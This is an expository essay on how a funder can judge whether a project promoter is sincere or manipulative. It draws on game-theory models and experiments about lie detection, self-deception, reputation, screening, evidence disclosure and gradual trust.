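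A promoter can fake this behaviour. If he knows in advance what the backer will ask, he can work out beforehand what he would lose by agreeing, then say yes immediately as if he hadn't thought about it. An immediate yes is also weak evidence if he can change his mind later. It is stronger evidence when the request surprises him and his answer binds him at once.

Surprise alone may not be enough to expose a lie. In the Dutch game show, the host sometimes unexpectedly asked finalists whether they would share, and nearly all said yes. Viewers' estimates of the chance of sharing then rose from 43 to 53 per cent for finalists who kept this promise, and fell from 56 to 52 per cent for those who broke it. Belot and colleagues conclude that viewers could tell the truthful answers from the lies. But the final estimates for the two groups were almost the same, and only 35 estimates concerned finalists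 who kept such a promise. Estimates also tended to move towards the middle whether or not the host had asked, which may explain part of the change.

The backer should also be reassured if a promoter keeps his promises without stopping to ask how much he could gain by letting her down. But if he agrees to build a clinic without asking what it will cost, he is being careless with her money.

### Convincing oneself first

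All these tests depend on a difference between what the promoter says and what he thinks, so they can fail if he profits from his optimism and also believes it. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in the 1970s that people may deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. A liar who knows the truth has to hide it and may show signs of strain. If he comes to believe his own story, he has nothing to hide and can speak with conviction. Trivers suggested that natural selection could favour self-deception because other people look for signs of lying.

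Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested the hypothesis in *Deception and self-deception* (2019), in two experiments with 688 people. Participants first did a difficult mental task. Half then learned that they could earn money by persuading others, face to face, that they had done well. Before meeting anyone, this half privately gave more overconfident estimates of their own performance than the rest. The researchers also gave participants imperfect feedback about their results, which made some more confident by chance, and the extra confidence made them more persuasive.

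Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and van der Weele looked for a similar effect outside the laboratory in *Self-Persuasion* (2022). At international debating competitions, organisers assign teams at random to argue for or against a motion. Debaters became more confident in the position they had to defend, and their beliefs about the relevant facts moved towards it. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after debaters had heard an hour of arguments from both sides, and when they could earn ten times as much for answering factual questions accurately.

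These experiments don't prove that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. A debater spends his time thinking of arguments for one side, which could change his mind even if it didn't improve his performance. And if listeners catch as few lies as the evidence on lie detection suggests, a liar has little reason to hide the truth from himself. Trivers's supporters can answer that conviction may persuade people in ways unrelated to hiding a lie, as the experiment with feedback suggests. Self-deception also has drawbacks, since a promoter who believes his own pitch may put his own savings into a bad project.

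People can deceive themselves even when they have no one else to persuade. *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) opens with a doctoral student who had produced little in six years of work. She told friends that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When one of them laughed and said she never would, she threw a glass of sherry in his face.

Their model separates three kinds of belief. A person's deep belief guides her actions, but she can't observe it directly. Her stated belief is what she says. Her experienced belief is what she concludes about herself after hearing herself say it. If she doesn't notice that she wants good news, she takes her own words at face value. The student, for example, might think she wouldn't have said she was about to finish unless it was true.

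If she does notice, her words no longer convince her. She may still say "I will finish this year", though it gives her little comfort, because "I won't finish" would be an admission she would have to believe. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suggest that the doubt this leaves may explain why self-deceived people are so touchy. A promoter's anger at being doubted is therefore not proof that he is sincere.

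They tested the model on 85 Princeton students who were unfamiliar with Korean writing. The students first sorted 100 Korean characters into "male-like" and "female-like", earning two cents each time they agreed with the majority of an earlier group. They then went through the characters again in a different order, guessing which kind each would be before seeing it and classifying it afterward. Each answer could earn two cents.

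A student who guessed "male" and then saw a female-looking character could admit the mistake or decide that the character looked male after all. Changing her mind couldn't make the guess correct and would probably lose her the payment for classifying the character, but it let her feel that she was doing well. The three best students in each group won $40, either for accurate classification or for accurate guesses.

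| What the $40 rewarded | Trials where students changed their classification to fit the guess | Trials where they changed it to contradict the guess |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate classification** | 18.3% | 11.7% |
| **Accurate guesses** | 23.4% | 8.6% |

The last column measures ordinary inconsistency. Students changed their minds in the flattering direction more often than such inconsistency would predict, especially when the large prize depended on their guesses.

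The model also shows how someone could do this while knowing why. Suppose a student always confirms her guesses and is aware of it. Confirming one then tells her nothing, so she still gives it an even chance of being right, while contradicting it would reduce that chance to zero. Let a be the value of a correct guess, c the value of a correct classification and λ the weight she puts on good news. Even if she knows deep down that the guess was wrong, she will confirm it when

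½λa > c.

The philosopher Alfred Mele argues that self-deception usually involves only biased judgement, not two conflicting beliefs. A person who wants something to be true gives too much weight to the evidence for it. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that this doesn't explain why people get upset when someone challenges the belief, or why attempts at self-deception sometimes fail. On either view, a promoter can speak with honest conviction about a claim he believes partly because it benefits him, so the backer doesn't need to settle this dispute.

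### Honest belief, good motives and accuracy

Suppose the backer had a perfect lie detector that showed whether the promoter believed his project would benefit everyone. All sincere optimists would pass, and so would every manipulator who had convinced himself. She could trust a promoter who passed only if no more than half of manipulators believed their own pitch. If 80 per cent did, a pass would raise her belief that he was a sincere optimist to just 56 per cent, and she would lose 3.3 on average by trusting him.

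A funder could give a promoter a lie detector test about his motive rather than his plans, but he may be wrong about either. A campaigner who joined for the status but has convinced himself that he cares about whales would pass. The test can catch a promoter who knowingly lies about why he wants the money, but it can't show what he will do with it.

Passing the test also wouldn't show that the promoter's forecast is right. The debaters randomly assigned to opposite sides came to hold different beliefs about the same facts, so they could not all have been right. If the promoter's optimism has grown with what he stands to gain, the backer doesn't know how much to subtract from his forecast, and he can't tell her because he thinks it is accurate.

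## What a good record shows

If the backer can't judge the promoter's motive from his manner, she can look at how he has treated people in earlier dealings. The prospect of further dealings may also keep him honest, whatever his motive.

Suppose she hires a known manipulator to look after a building. He earns 2 in each round if he is honest with her money. He could take 9 instead, but she would find out and never deal with him again. As in the envelope game, he stays honest if the relationship is worth at least as much to him as the 9 he could take, which requires at least a 78 per cent chance of another round. She can then believe him when he says that the roof needs mending, although it costs him nothing to say so. Something similar may happen among animals that meet repeatedly. *Cheap talk when interests conflict* presents a model in which such animals evolve honest signals that take little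 effort, even though their interests conflict, and gives the example of calls between female rhesus macaques.

But she can infer little about his motive from his honesty, because he would behave this way even if he cared nothing for her. A large enough temptation would still make him cheat.

### Friends, enemies and the moment to cash in

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) models a receiver who doesn't know whether her adviser is a friend, who shares her goals, or an enemy, who has opposite ones. After each round, she learns whether he told the truth. He becomes credible by repeatedly giving her accurate and valuable information, which an enemy can do too. An enemy who tells the truth helps her now but makes her more likely to believe him later. Once she catches him in a lie, she will never believe him again. An enemy therefore has reason to tell the truth while little is at stake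 and use his reputation to deceive her when the stakes are high.

The psychologist Robert Cialdini describes a waiter who used this tactic. When the first customer in a large party ordered a starter, the waiter would say it wasn't good that evening and suggest a cheaper one. The party then trusted him when he recommended an expensive wine.

*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* uses a game based on Sobel's model. In each of 20 rounds, the sender sees whether a number is 0 or 1 and reports a 0 or a 1 to the receiver. The receiver then chooses a figure between 0 and 1 and loses the square of its distance from the true number. The fifth round counts five times as much as any other. One sender in five is a machine that always tells the truth, and the rest are enemies, who gain whatever the receiver loses. The table shows the equilibrium as long as the sender hasn't lied.

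| Round | Probability that the sender is the honest machine | Enemies who lie, of those who haven't yet | Probability of a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 48% | 39% |
| 2 | 33% | 46% | 31% |
| 3 | 47% | 39% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 20% | 8% |
| 5 (counts five times) | 65% | 100% | 35% |

If every enemy waited until the fifth round to lie, the receiver would believe the first four messages and distrust the fifth, so enemies would gain little by waiting. In equilibrium, an enemy expects a payoff of about 2.4 over the first five rounds whether he lies at once or waits until the fifth. Only about 14 per cent of enemies wait that long. The receiver should trust the sender more with each round up to the fourth, then much less in the fifth, even if he has never lied to her.

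### Reputation by imitation

David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a small chance of meeting a sincere person can keep selfish people cooperating for a long time in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times. In Susan and Roberto's joint project, each gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack. If only one works hard, the worker gets 5 and the slacker gets 8. If both know that both are selfish, they will slack in the last round whatever has happened before. Neither then has a reason to work hard in the second-to-last round, and so on back to the first.

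Now suppose Roberto thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Susan is sincere and will work hard until he slacks. Suppose he also expects a selfish Susan to slack from the start. If he works hard in the first round and she is selfish, he loses 1. If she is sincere, he can keep working hard until the last round and gain T − 1 over a game of T rounds, compared with slacking throughout. It is worth giving her a chance when

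0.1(T − 1) > 0.9,

that is, when there are more than ten rounds. In a game that long, selfish players who slack throughout are therefore not in equilibrium. A selfish Susan has reason to imitate a sincere one, so that Roberto keeps working hard until near the end. Kreps and his colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone slacks has a limit, which doesn't rise with the length of the game.

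Imitation also affects what the backer can learn from a trial. Suppose she first gives the promoter a small job in which a manipulator could steal 3, then decides whether to trust him with the project. If all manipulators did the job honestly, she would still think him equally likely to be sincere or a manipulator, and would refuse him. If they all stole, she would trust anyone who had been honest, so a manipulator would gain more by doing the job honestly and then stealing the 9 from the project.

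In equilibrium, half the manipulators steal in the small job. A promoter who does that job honestly is then sincere with probability two thirds, and she trusts him one time in three. A manipulator therefore expects 3 whether he steals or waits. If he could have stolen 6 in the small job, she could trust a promoter who did it honestly two times in three, because a manipulator would give up more by waiting.

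If she starts out 80 per cent sure that the promoter is sincere, she will trust him after the small job as long as he doesn't steal. Every manipulator then does the job honestly, so she learns nothing from it.

### How many clean rounds are enough

Suppose instead that a manipulator behaves well in a small matter 90 per cent of the time and a sincere promoter always does. Each clean round then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. A backer who starts at even odds needs a combined ratio of 2, which takes seven clean rounds, since six give 1.88 and seven give 2.09. A backer who starts at one chance in four that the promoter is sincere needs 18 rounds. If manipulators behave well 99 per cent of the time, even the backer who starts at even odds needs 69 rounds.

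These figures assume that each manipulator is equally likely to misbehave in every round. Suppose instead that nine manipulators in ten always behave well in small matters and the tenth never does. The first round exposes the tenth. Later rounds give the backer no new information, so her belief stays at 53 per cent after one clean round or a thousand.

If all manipulators wait for the first large temptation, she learns nothing even from the first small round. They may lose little by waiting. Suppose a manipulator can steal 1 now, which would end the relationship, or behave well for seven rounds and then take 9. If the relationship has a chance w of surviving each round, he expects 9w⁷ from waiting, which is more than 1 when w is above 73 per cent. A record of small honest acts is therefore least useful when manipulators can count on a larger opportunity later.

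### Receivers who know only the average

The backer could still be misled if she knows exactly how often manipulators misbehave but not when. *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) models people who know how others behave on average across a group of situations and adopt the simplest explanation that fits.

Suppose each promoter handles nine small matters and then a large one. Every manipulator behaves well in the small matters and cheats in the large one. The backer has correctly heard that manipulators behave well 90 per cent of the time, but she assumes that this rate is the same for every matter. After nine clean rounds, she puts the chance that the promoter is sincere at 72 per cent and the chance that he will cheat next at less than 3 per cent. The true chance that he will cheat is still 50 per cent, because sincere promoters and manipulators have identical records so far.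 She trusts him and loses 5 on average.

Ettinger and Jehiel (2005) illustrate the mistake in an earlier version, *Towards a Theory of Deception*, with the Grimms' tale of the wolf and the seven young kids. The mother goat tells her kids that they can recognise the wolf by his rough voice and black feet. These are good signs in general, but the kids twice refuse to let the wolf in and tell him which sign gave him away. He returns with a soft voice and white feet, and they let him in. Ettinger and Jehiel connect this to the fundamental attribution error, psychologists' term for the tendency to overlook how far a person's behaviour depends on the situation.

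In Kreps and his colleagues' model, by contrast, players who judge others by their conduct know how each type behaves. A manipulator can imitate a sincere person, but the players judging him allow for this and are right on average.

People in Paris who played the game in the table came closer to Ettinger and Jehiel's account. *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* reports on 417 participants, most of whom played the version described above or one of several variations. The receivers knew that human senders lied about half the time overall. In equilibrium, 14 per cent of human senders would tell the truth four times and then lie in the fifth round, but 28 per cent did. Those senders averaged 361 points over the first five rounds, compared with 292 for senders who lied earlier.

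In the fifth round, receivers trusted a sender who had told the truth four times about as much as they had in the fourth. They should have been warier, because by then the sender was slightly more likely to be a human about to lie than the honest machine. The results fit a model in which three quarters of players reason from averages and one quarter are fully rational. Telling receivers what the senders stood to gain made little difference at first, though receivers learned something from repeated play.

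### Honest advisers who shade the truth

Honest people may also change their behaviour to protect their records. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, gives the example of a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, a policymaker will think she is more likely to be racist and will discount her later advice. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks is wrong.

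Suppose the backer asks an adviser whether each project is good or bad, and the two are equally likely. The adviser's private information is right three times in four. He is equally likely to be honest and want what she wants, or biased and want her to spend as much as possible. If honest advisers report what they think and biased ones praise every project, she should judge him as follows.

| What the adviser did | Probability that he is honest if the project proves good | Probability that he is honest if it proves bad |
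|---|---|---|
| **Praised it** | 43% | 20% |
| **Criticised it** | 100% | 100% |

An honest adviser loses credibility when he praises a project and gains it when he criticises one, whether or not he is right. If he thinks a project is good, he must therefore choose between saying so, which helps with the current decision, and protecting his credibility for the next one.

Suppose the backer spends in proportion to the chance that the project is good, and her loss is the square of the gap between her spending and the right amount. If a biased adviser cares equally about this decision and the next, he praises everything. An honest adviser tells the truth until the next decision matters to him about 12 times as much as this one. Even if he isn't vain, he may then misreport so that the backer will listen to him when more is at stake.

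If honest advisers sometimes criticise good projects, the backer learns less about a project from criticism. A false criticism then does less harm, so honest advisers have even more reason to make one. Morris proves that if the later decision matters enough, the backer learns nothing from the first conversation about the project's quality or the adviser's honesty. In models of costly signals, a stronger wish to stand out can help honest people do so, but here it prevents them when it is strong enough.

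Attention to reputation can still help the backer overall. Biased advisers may give more truthful advice to protect their credibility, and she may find out who they are before a more important decision. *Good Lies* (2019) finds that some misreporting can be better than complete truthfulness if the lies come mainly from biased advisers, because the lies reveal who those advisers are. Morris shows that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of information when honest advisers shade the truth.

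Morris's result depends on everyone knowing which way a biased adviser leans. Sobel's enemy doesn't favour a fixed action but wants the receiver to do the opposite of whatever is right, so an honest adviser who tells the truth doesn't look like him. Honest advisers can also avoid the problem if they can later prove what they knew. Even without proof, some may prefer to say the suspicious thing. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, extend Morris's model and find that unbiased experts sometimes deliberately take an unpopular position to improve their reputations.

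### How concern for reputation can stop trade

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) presents a model in which concern for reputation destroys all the gains from trade. A car mechanic's customers each visit at most once. Each car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic shares the customer's gains and losses, while a crooked one replaces every engine. Later customers see which repairs he made but not what the cars needed.

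Suppose a customer gains 10 from the right repair, loses 20 from the wrong one and gets 0 by staying away. A crooked mechanic makes the right repair half the time, so she loses 5 on average by hiring him. If an honest mechanic always made the right repair, she would hire any mechanic with at least a one-third chance of being honest.

Suppose also that 90 per cent of mechanics are honest. Honest mechanics replace half the engines and crooked ones replace all of them, so each new engine halves the odds that the mechanic is honest. After four in a row, the probability that he is honest is 36 per cent and customers still come. A fifth would lower it to 22 per cent, and customers would stop coming.

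Suppose the fifth car really needs a new engine. An honest mechanic who replaces it will get no more customers. If he does a tune-up instead, he and the customer both lose 20, but he proves he is honest, because a crooked mechanic never does one. If customers will always hire a mechanic they know to be honest, he is better off doing the tune-up when the chance of another customer is above three quarters.

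The fifth customer can predict that an honest mechanic will give her a tune-up and a crooked one will give her a new engine, whatever her car needs. She expects to lose 5 with either, so she stays away. A fourth new engine in a row would therefore end the mechanic's business, which gives an honest mechanic the same reason to do a tune-up on the fourth car, so the fourth customer stays away too. The same reasoning applies to the third, second and first customers, so nobody ever hires him.

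Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, notes that this happens however small the chance that a mechanic is crooked, as long as an honest mechanic cares enough about future business. If customers might refuse even a mechanic they know to be honest, they can sometimes hire a mechanic in equilibrium, but the honest mechanic's average payoff still falls towards zero as he becomes more patient.

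Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2002) show in *When is Reputation Bad?* that the problem can arise only if customers are free to stay away and anything the mechanic does to make them want to hire him risks making him look crooked. In their example, customers would hire a mechanic if at least a third of mechanics always made the right repair, whatever it did to their reputations. A smaller share may not be enough, even if crooked mechanics are rare. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses can also be avoided when customers, like the mechanic, have long-term interests.

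A sincere promoter may face the mechanic's problem if a building needs expensive foundations. Manipulators often ask for more money, so he may choose cheap foundations to avoid looking like one. A backer who judges promoters only by whether they stay within budget encourages this choice. She should have an engineer check what the ground required before she counts the cost against him.

### What to look for in a record

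A choice is stronger evidence than many small acts of honesty if the promoter lost something by it, or if a manipulator would have had to give up a large gain to make it. Suppose a client once overpaid him by a year's profit, and he pointed out the mistake. If 95 per cent of sincere promoters would do this but only 30 per cent of manipulators would, the likelihood ratio is about 3.2. That is about as much evidence as 11 clean rounds in the earlier example, and it raises the backer's belief that he is sincere from 50 to 76 per cent. She should check that he could have kept the money without being caught, because a manipulator would also have returned it if the client was bound to find the mistake.

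Choices the promoter thought nobody would see are useful for the same reason. A manipulator behaves well in small matters to win trust in larger ones, but this gives him no reason to behave well when he expects no one to find out. The backer might learn from an old ledger that the promoter paid a supplier who had forgotten to send a bill. As with a hidden gift, this counts for less if the promoter led her to the ledger.

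The backer also needs to know what kind of news would have reached her. Wolitzky describes a model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn in which firms choose whether to invest in quality. If customers hear only about successes, well-regarded firms have little reason to keep investing, because another success would hardly improve their reputations. If customers hear only about failures, these firms have the most to lose and so the most reason to invest. By the same reasoning, the backer can learn little from a promoter's lack of scandals if his former partners signed agreements not to talk.

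The most revealing part of a record may be how the promoter behaved after he gained power or no longer needed the people he was dealing with. Suppose he treated investors well for ten years while raising money, then gained control of the company. A manipulator could have behaved just as well for those ten years, so the backer should look mainly at what he did afterwards. She can check whether he kept publishing the accounts when nobody could make him, and whether he honoured promises to people who could no longer help him. His conduct near the end of a partnership is also informative, because by then he had little future business to protect.

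A good name may also have a new owner. Wolitzky reports a finding by Mailath and Samuelson that, in a market where new firms can buy old names, some incompetent owners buy highly regarded ones and deplete their reputations. If the promoter has taken over a respected charity, its record is evidence about the people who used to run it.

A young promoter may never have had much to gain by betraying anyone. The backer can start him on something small, but if she has only seen him behave well in small matters, she still doesn't know what he would do when he could take 9. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies repeated cheap talk in which one side controls the stakes.

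## Designing a test the two types answer differently

The backer can offer the promoter a choice that a sincere promoter and a manipulator would make differently. Economists call this screening. Unlike in most of the signalling games so far, the receiver sets the terms first and learns about the sender from the ones he accepts. Insurers screen drivers when they sell a cheap policy with a large excess alongside an expensive one with none. Careful drivers, who seldom claim, tend to choose the cheap one.

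The backer screened promoters by offering to fund only those who gave up their profit and paid a fee. She can also screen them without charging the sincere ones. In that example, a project without profit was worth 5 to a sincere promoter and 2 to a manipulator. Suppose she lets every promoter choose between running the project without profit and taking 3 in cash to go away. The sincere promoter runs the project and the manipulator takes the cash, so the backer gains 3.5 per promoter on average. But people with no project may also turn up to collect the 3.

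### The judgment of Solomon

In the Bible, two women each claim to be the mother of the same baby. King Solomon orders his men to cut the baby in two and give each woman half. One woman begs him to give the baby to her rival rather than kill it, while the rival agrees to the division. Solomon gives the baby to the woman who was willing to give it up.

Solomon's test worked because the impostor didn't realise which answer would win. If she had known, she would also have begged him to spare the child, and he would have learned nothing from hearing the same answer from both women. An impostor who has heard the story can pass the test by giving the real mother's answer.

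A test that uses payments doesn't depend on surprise. Suppose the child is worth 10 to the mother and 4 to the impostor, and both women know who the mother is. The king asks the first woman whether the child is hers. If she says no, the second woman gets the child. If she says yes, the second woman can accept the claim or challenge it. If the second woman challenges it, she pays 6 and gets the child, and the first woman pays a fine of 1.

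An impostor won't pay 6 for something worth 4 to her, so a mother who goes first can safely say yes. If the impostor goes first, she knows the mother would challenge her, because the mother would still gain 4 by doing so. The impostor therefore says no to avoid the fine. Either way, the mother gets the child and nobody pays anything, even if the king announces the rules in advance.

The backer can't copy this test directly, because a manipulator gains more from her trust than a sincere promoter does. She has to change what the promoter gains from it, as she did by removing the profit, or ask for evidence that a manipulator is less likely to have.

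### When silence counts against the speaker

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that a receiver can sometimes learn everything from evidence that the sender is free to withhold. Suppose each promoter has run one earlier project, and an auditor has certified that 90, 70, 50, 30 or 10 per cent of the money reached the public, with each figure equally common. A promoter can show his certificate or withhold it, but he can't forge one, and he wants the backer's estimate of his figure to be as high as possible.

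1. If nobody showed a certificate, she would expect the average figure, 50 per cent. Promoters with 90 or 70 would do better by showing theirs.
2. The silent promoters would then have 50, 30 or 10, for an average of 30. The promoter with 50 would now show his certificate.
3. Only promoters with 30 or 10 would remain silent, for an average of 20, so the promoter with 30 would show his too.
4. The backer can then conclude that anyone who stays silent has a figure of 10.

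Economists call this process unravelling. It gives the backer a reason to ask what a promoter has left out. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model costs less over its lifetime, counting price and fuel. A buyer who reasons this way would ask about repairs, which the chart leaves out.

Among other conditions, the argument requires the backer to know that the promoter has the evidence. Suppose half of sincere promoters can show clean accounts, while the other half have lost theirs and manipulators have none to show. If a promoter stays silent, her belief that he is sincere falls from 50 to 33 per cent. If she had started at 80 per cent, it would fall only to 67 per cent, and a silent manipulator could still win her trust.

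Every promoter must also want her to think as well of him as possible, which may not be the case if she sets the terms of the deal. If his accounts prove that he could run the project on half the money, she may offer him only half, so even a sincere promoter has a reason to keep them private.

Proof must also take little money or effort to get. If getting the certificate were as bad for a promoter as a 15-point fall in her estimate, the one with 30 per cent would stay silent. Proving his figure would leave him with the equivalent of 15, compared with 20 for staying silent.

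Finally, the backer must notice what a promoter leaves out. In experiments on marketing, consumers were far too forgiving of sellers who withheld relevant information. The backer can guard against this mistake by listing the documents she wants before she meets anyone and asking every promoter for all of them. Because no auditor can certify a motive, she can only ask for records that sincere promoters are more likely to have.

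### Starting small

The backer can also create a record by risking a little of her money first. Suppose she gives the promoter a tenth of the project. She gains 1 if he handles it honestly, whatever his type, and loses 2 if he steals from it. If 60 per cent of manipulators steal at this stage, the other 40 per cent pass the test, as do all sincere promoters. Good conduct therefore raises her belief that he is sincere from 50 per cent to 1/1.4, or 71 per cent, which is enough for her to trust him with the rest.

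The figure falls if manipulators learn to wait. The table's last column gives her average gain per promoter from the whole plan if she trusts everyone who passes.

| Manipulators who take the small gain | Probability that a promoter who passes is sincere | Backer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 4.0 |
| 80% | 83% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 71% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 40% | 63% | −0.5 |
| 0% | 50% | −3.5 |

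A manipulator has good reason to wait, because he could steal only 0.9 from the first tenth of the project but 8.1 from the rest. He gains on average by waiting if his chance of getting the rest is more than one in nine. If the backer exposed a third of the project first, the manipulator could steal 3 at once or 6 later, so he would need a better than even chance of getting the rest to gain by waiting. But the backer would then lose 6.7, rather than 2, to each manipulator who stole at once.

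Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016), in *Starting Small*, studied how much to stake first in a prisoner's dilemma that each pair played twice. In an earlier experiment, pairs had earned most when about a third of the total stakes were at risk in the first game. If the first stake is too small, cooperating is little evidence of how a player will act in the second game. When players could choose the stakes themselves, they moved towards a similar split and earned more than when the experimenters imposed it. Both players could cheat in this game, so the best first stake for a backer may be different.

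She can also remove the manipulator's reason to wait by raising the stakes slowly over many rounds. Suppose he gets nothing from honest work, and each round has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another. He does better to steal now if the next stake is at most 11 per cent larger, because 0.9 × 1.11 is just under 1. At that rate, she would need 22 increases to get from a tenth of the full stake to the full stake. If he also earned a fee of 0.5 per round at the full stake, and proportionately less at smaller ones, each increase would have to be below 5 per cent, and she would need 48 increases.

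Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, models partners who are unsure of each other and jointly decide how fast to raise the stakes. His *Starting Small and Commitment* finds that two good partners can build up cooperation however pessimistic they are about each other at first. For example, if the backer thought only one promoter in ten was sincere, she could start with a hundredth of the project.

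A backer who plans to raise the stakes slowly can find it hard to stick to the plan. Once an honest round or two has convinced her, she will want to jump straight to the full stake, and a manipulator who expects this will wait for it. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, study a principal who can revise her plan in this way and doesn't know how much the agent would gain from betrayal. In the equilibria that survive such revisions, the stakes still rise gradually. Agents who would gain more from betrayal betray no later than those who would gain less, so the principal screens out the most tempted first.

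Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (*Building trust*, 2021) ran experiments with 684 students in which one player could place low, medium or high trust in another. One receiver in eight was a computer that always repaid trust. In the first round of the basic version, human receivers repaid low trust 59 per cent of the time but high trust 24 per cent. The computer was therefore 1.7 times as likely as a student to repay low trust and 4.2 times as likely to repay high trust, so repaying low trust was weak evidence that a receiver was the computer. Many students said they had copied the computer in the hope of being trusted with more.

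Pairs in the basic version, who could start small, also earned less together than pairs who could choose only between high trust and none. Gradual trust raised joint earnings only in a version with low returns to trust and three computers in eight that always cheated. Receivers tended to be more trustworthy when nobody could test them with small amounts. Kartal and colleagues suggest that frequent testing may have signalled distrust and discouraged people who would otherwise have been honest.

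### Published tests and how to pass them

*A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2012) begins with a man outside a full bar in Tel Aviv. The hostess told him that he could get in only if he was meeting a friend already inside. He lied and said that he was, which he wouldn't have known to do if she hadn't told him the condition.

In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, a listener publishes rules for the answers she will accept and can't check whether the answers are true. A fully rational speaker can pass any such test by working out a set of answers that fits. But Glazer and Rubinstein assume that most people start from the truth. If their true answers break a rule, they change the answer specified by that rule. If the new answers also fail, they go back to the truth and try another broken rule, and if nothing works, they give up.

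The wording of a test affects who can cheat. Suppose an employer asks three yes-or-no questions and wants people who would truthfully give the same answer to all three. Six of the eight possible sets of answers are inconsistent. All the rules in the table accept only three yeses or three noes.

| Published rule | Inconsistent people who can get through |
|---|---|
| The second and third answers must match the first. | All six kinds |
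| The second answer must match the first, and the third must match the second. | Four of the six |
| The questions form a circle. If two neighbouring answers differ, the next answer must match the second of the two. | None |

Someone whose true answers are yes, yes and no breaks the last rule. His second and third answers differ, so the next answer in the circle, his first, must match his third. If he changes his first answer to no, he has no, yes and no, which also breaks the rule. Correcting each inconsistent set of answers this way produces another, a pattern Glazer and Rubinstein call a "circle of lies".

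An online experiment tested the model with people who had taken a course in game theory. Participants answered three questions about their bedtime, their favourite cake and whether they were born on an odd or even date. They then saw six rules and had to say how they would answer if they wanted to enter a lottery that accepted only certain answers. Of those whose true answers fitted the rules, 80 per cent gave acceptable answers, as did 54 per cent of those whose true answers broke a rule that pointed to an acceptable set, and 36 per cent of everyone else. Those in the last group who succeeded took a median of 317 seconds, compared with 125 for those who could tell the truth.

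A published test whose answers can't be verified may stop an applicant who has little time and no adviser, but a manipulator with a week to prepare can work out what to say. Keeping the test secret prevents this only until it leaks, which can happen after one use. Secrecy also leaves sincere promoters unsure what to bring and makes it harder for anyone to check that the backer treats people fairly.

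The backer can often publish the method and keep only the details secret. Suppose a manipulator has hidden ten false invoices among a hundred. If the backer announces that she will check 20 at random but doesn't say which, she has a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one false invoice. The manipulator knows the rule but not which invoices to clean up.

Follow-up questions are also hard to prepare for. In *What makes communication informative?*, Anbarci, Feltovich and Gürdal had two senders, who each knew both their qualities, compete to be chosen by a receiver who wanted the higher-quality one. When senders could send only one message, whether a number or free text, receivers did no better than chance. When receivers could question both senders in private online chats, they chose correctly almost two thirds of the time. They did well only when the senders' claims were both precise and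 consistent with each other. The backer could similarly question the promoter and a former partner separately about the same events.

### Adding up the evidence

By Bayes' rule, the backer can multiply the likelihood ratios of two pieces of evidence if they are independent within each type. This means that passing one test must not change the chance of passing the other, either among manipulators or among sincere promoters.

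Suppose a supplier whom she picked from old records says the promoter always paid on time. If she would hear this about 80 per cent of sincere promoters and 50 per cent of manipulators, the ratio is 1.6. Her random check of invoices also finds nothing wrong, as it would for 90 per cent of sincere promoters and 60 per cent of manipulators, a ratio of 1.5. Either result alone would leave her below her threshold of two thirds. If they are independent, the combined ratio is

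1.6 × 1.5 = 2.4,

which makes her 71 per cent sure that he is sincere.

Suppose her evidence is two newspaper articles praising the promoter, each with a ratio of 1.6. If she multiplied the ratios, she would get 2.56, feel 72 per cent sure and trust him. But if both reporters had copied the same press release, the second article would add nothing, so the ratio would still be 1.6 and the probability 62 per cent. She would then lose 1.5 on average by trusting him.

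Most evidence falls between these cases. The combined ratio is the first item's ratio multiplied by the second item's ratio among promoters who already have the first. Suppose that, after one good article, 90 per cent of sincere promoters and 80 per cent of manipulators get another. The second article's ratio is then 1.125, which raises the combined ratio from 1.6 to 1.8. Starting from even odds, that gives a 64 per cent probability that the promoter is sincere.

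She must also count the evidence against him. In the earlier example, half of sincere promoters and all manipulators had no accounts to show, so missing accounts have a ratio of 0.5. If the missing accounts were independent of the supplier's report and the invoice check, they would reduce the combined ratio from 2.4 to 1.2, and she should refuse.

### Making trust safe with either type

The backer may not need to know the promoter's type if she can limit the harm he could do. If the most she can lose is L, she should trust him when the probability that he is sincere is at least

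L/(10 + L).

With a possible loss of 20, the minimum probability she needs is two thirds. If she limits the loss to 10, it falls to one half, and if she limits it to 5, it falls to one third.

Paying in stages is one way to limit the risk of exploitation. Pitchford and Snyder (2004), in *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, model a seller who won't invest all at once because the buyer could then exploit him. They show that he may still invest gradually.

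Suppose the backer pays in ten instalments, releasing each only after an engineer she has chosen approves the work so far. A manipulator can then steal only one instalment, which brings him 0.9 and costs her 2. She also promises him a fee of 2 when the project is finished, which he loses if he steals. He will therefore finish the work honestly if he has at least a 45 per cent chance of collecting the fee. If his honest work is as good as a sincere promoter's, she gains 8 whichever type she has hired. A perfect test of motive would bring her only 5 on average, because she would turn the manipulators away.

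If the backer and the promoter own the building jointly and neither can sell it without the other's signature, he can't sell it alone and run off with the proceeds. But he could also block a sale that she needs. In *Partnerships based on Joint Ownership*, Blonski and Herbold (2024) work out when joint ownership gives partners the best incentives to cooperate.

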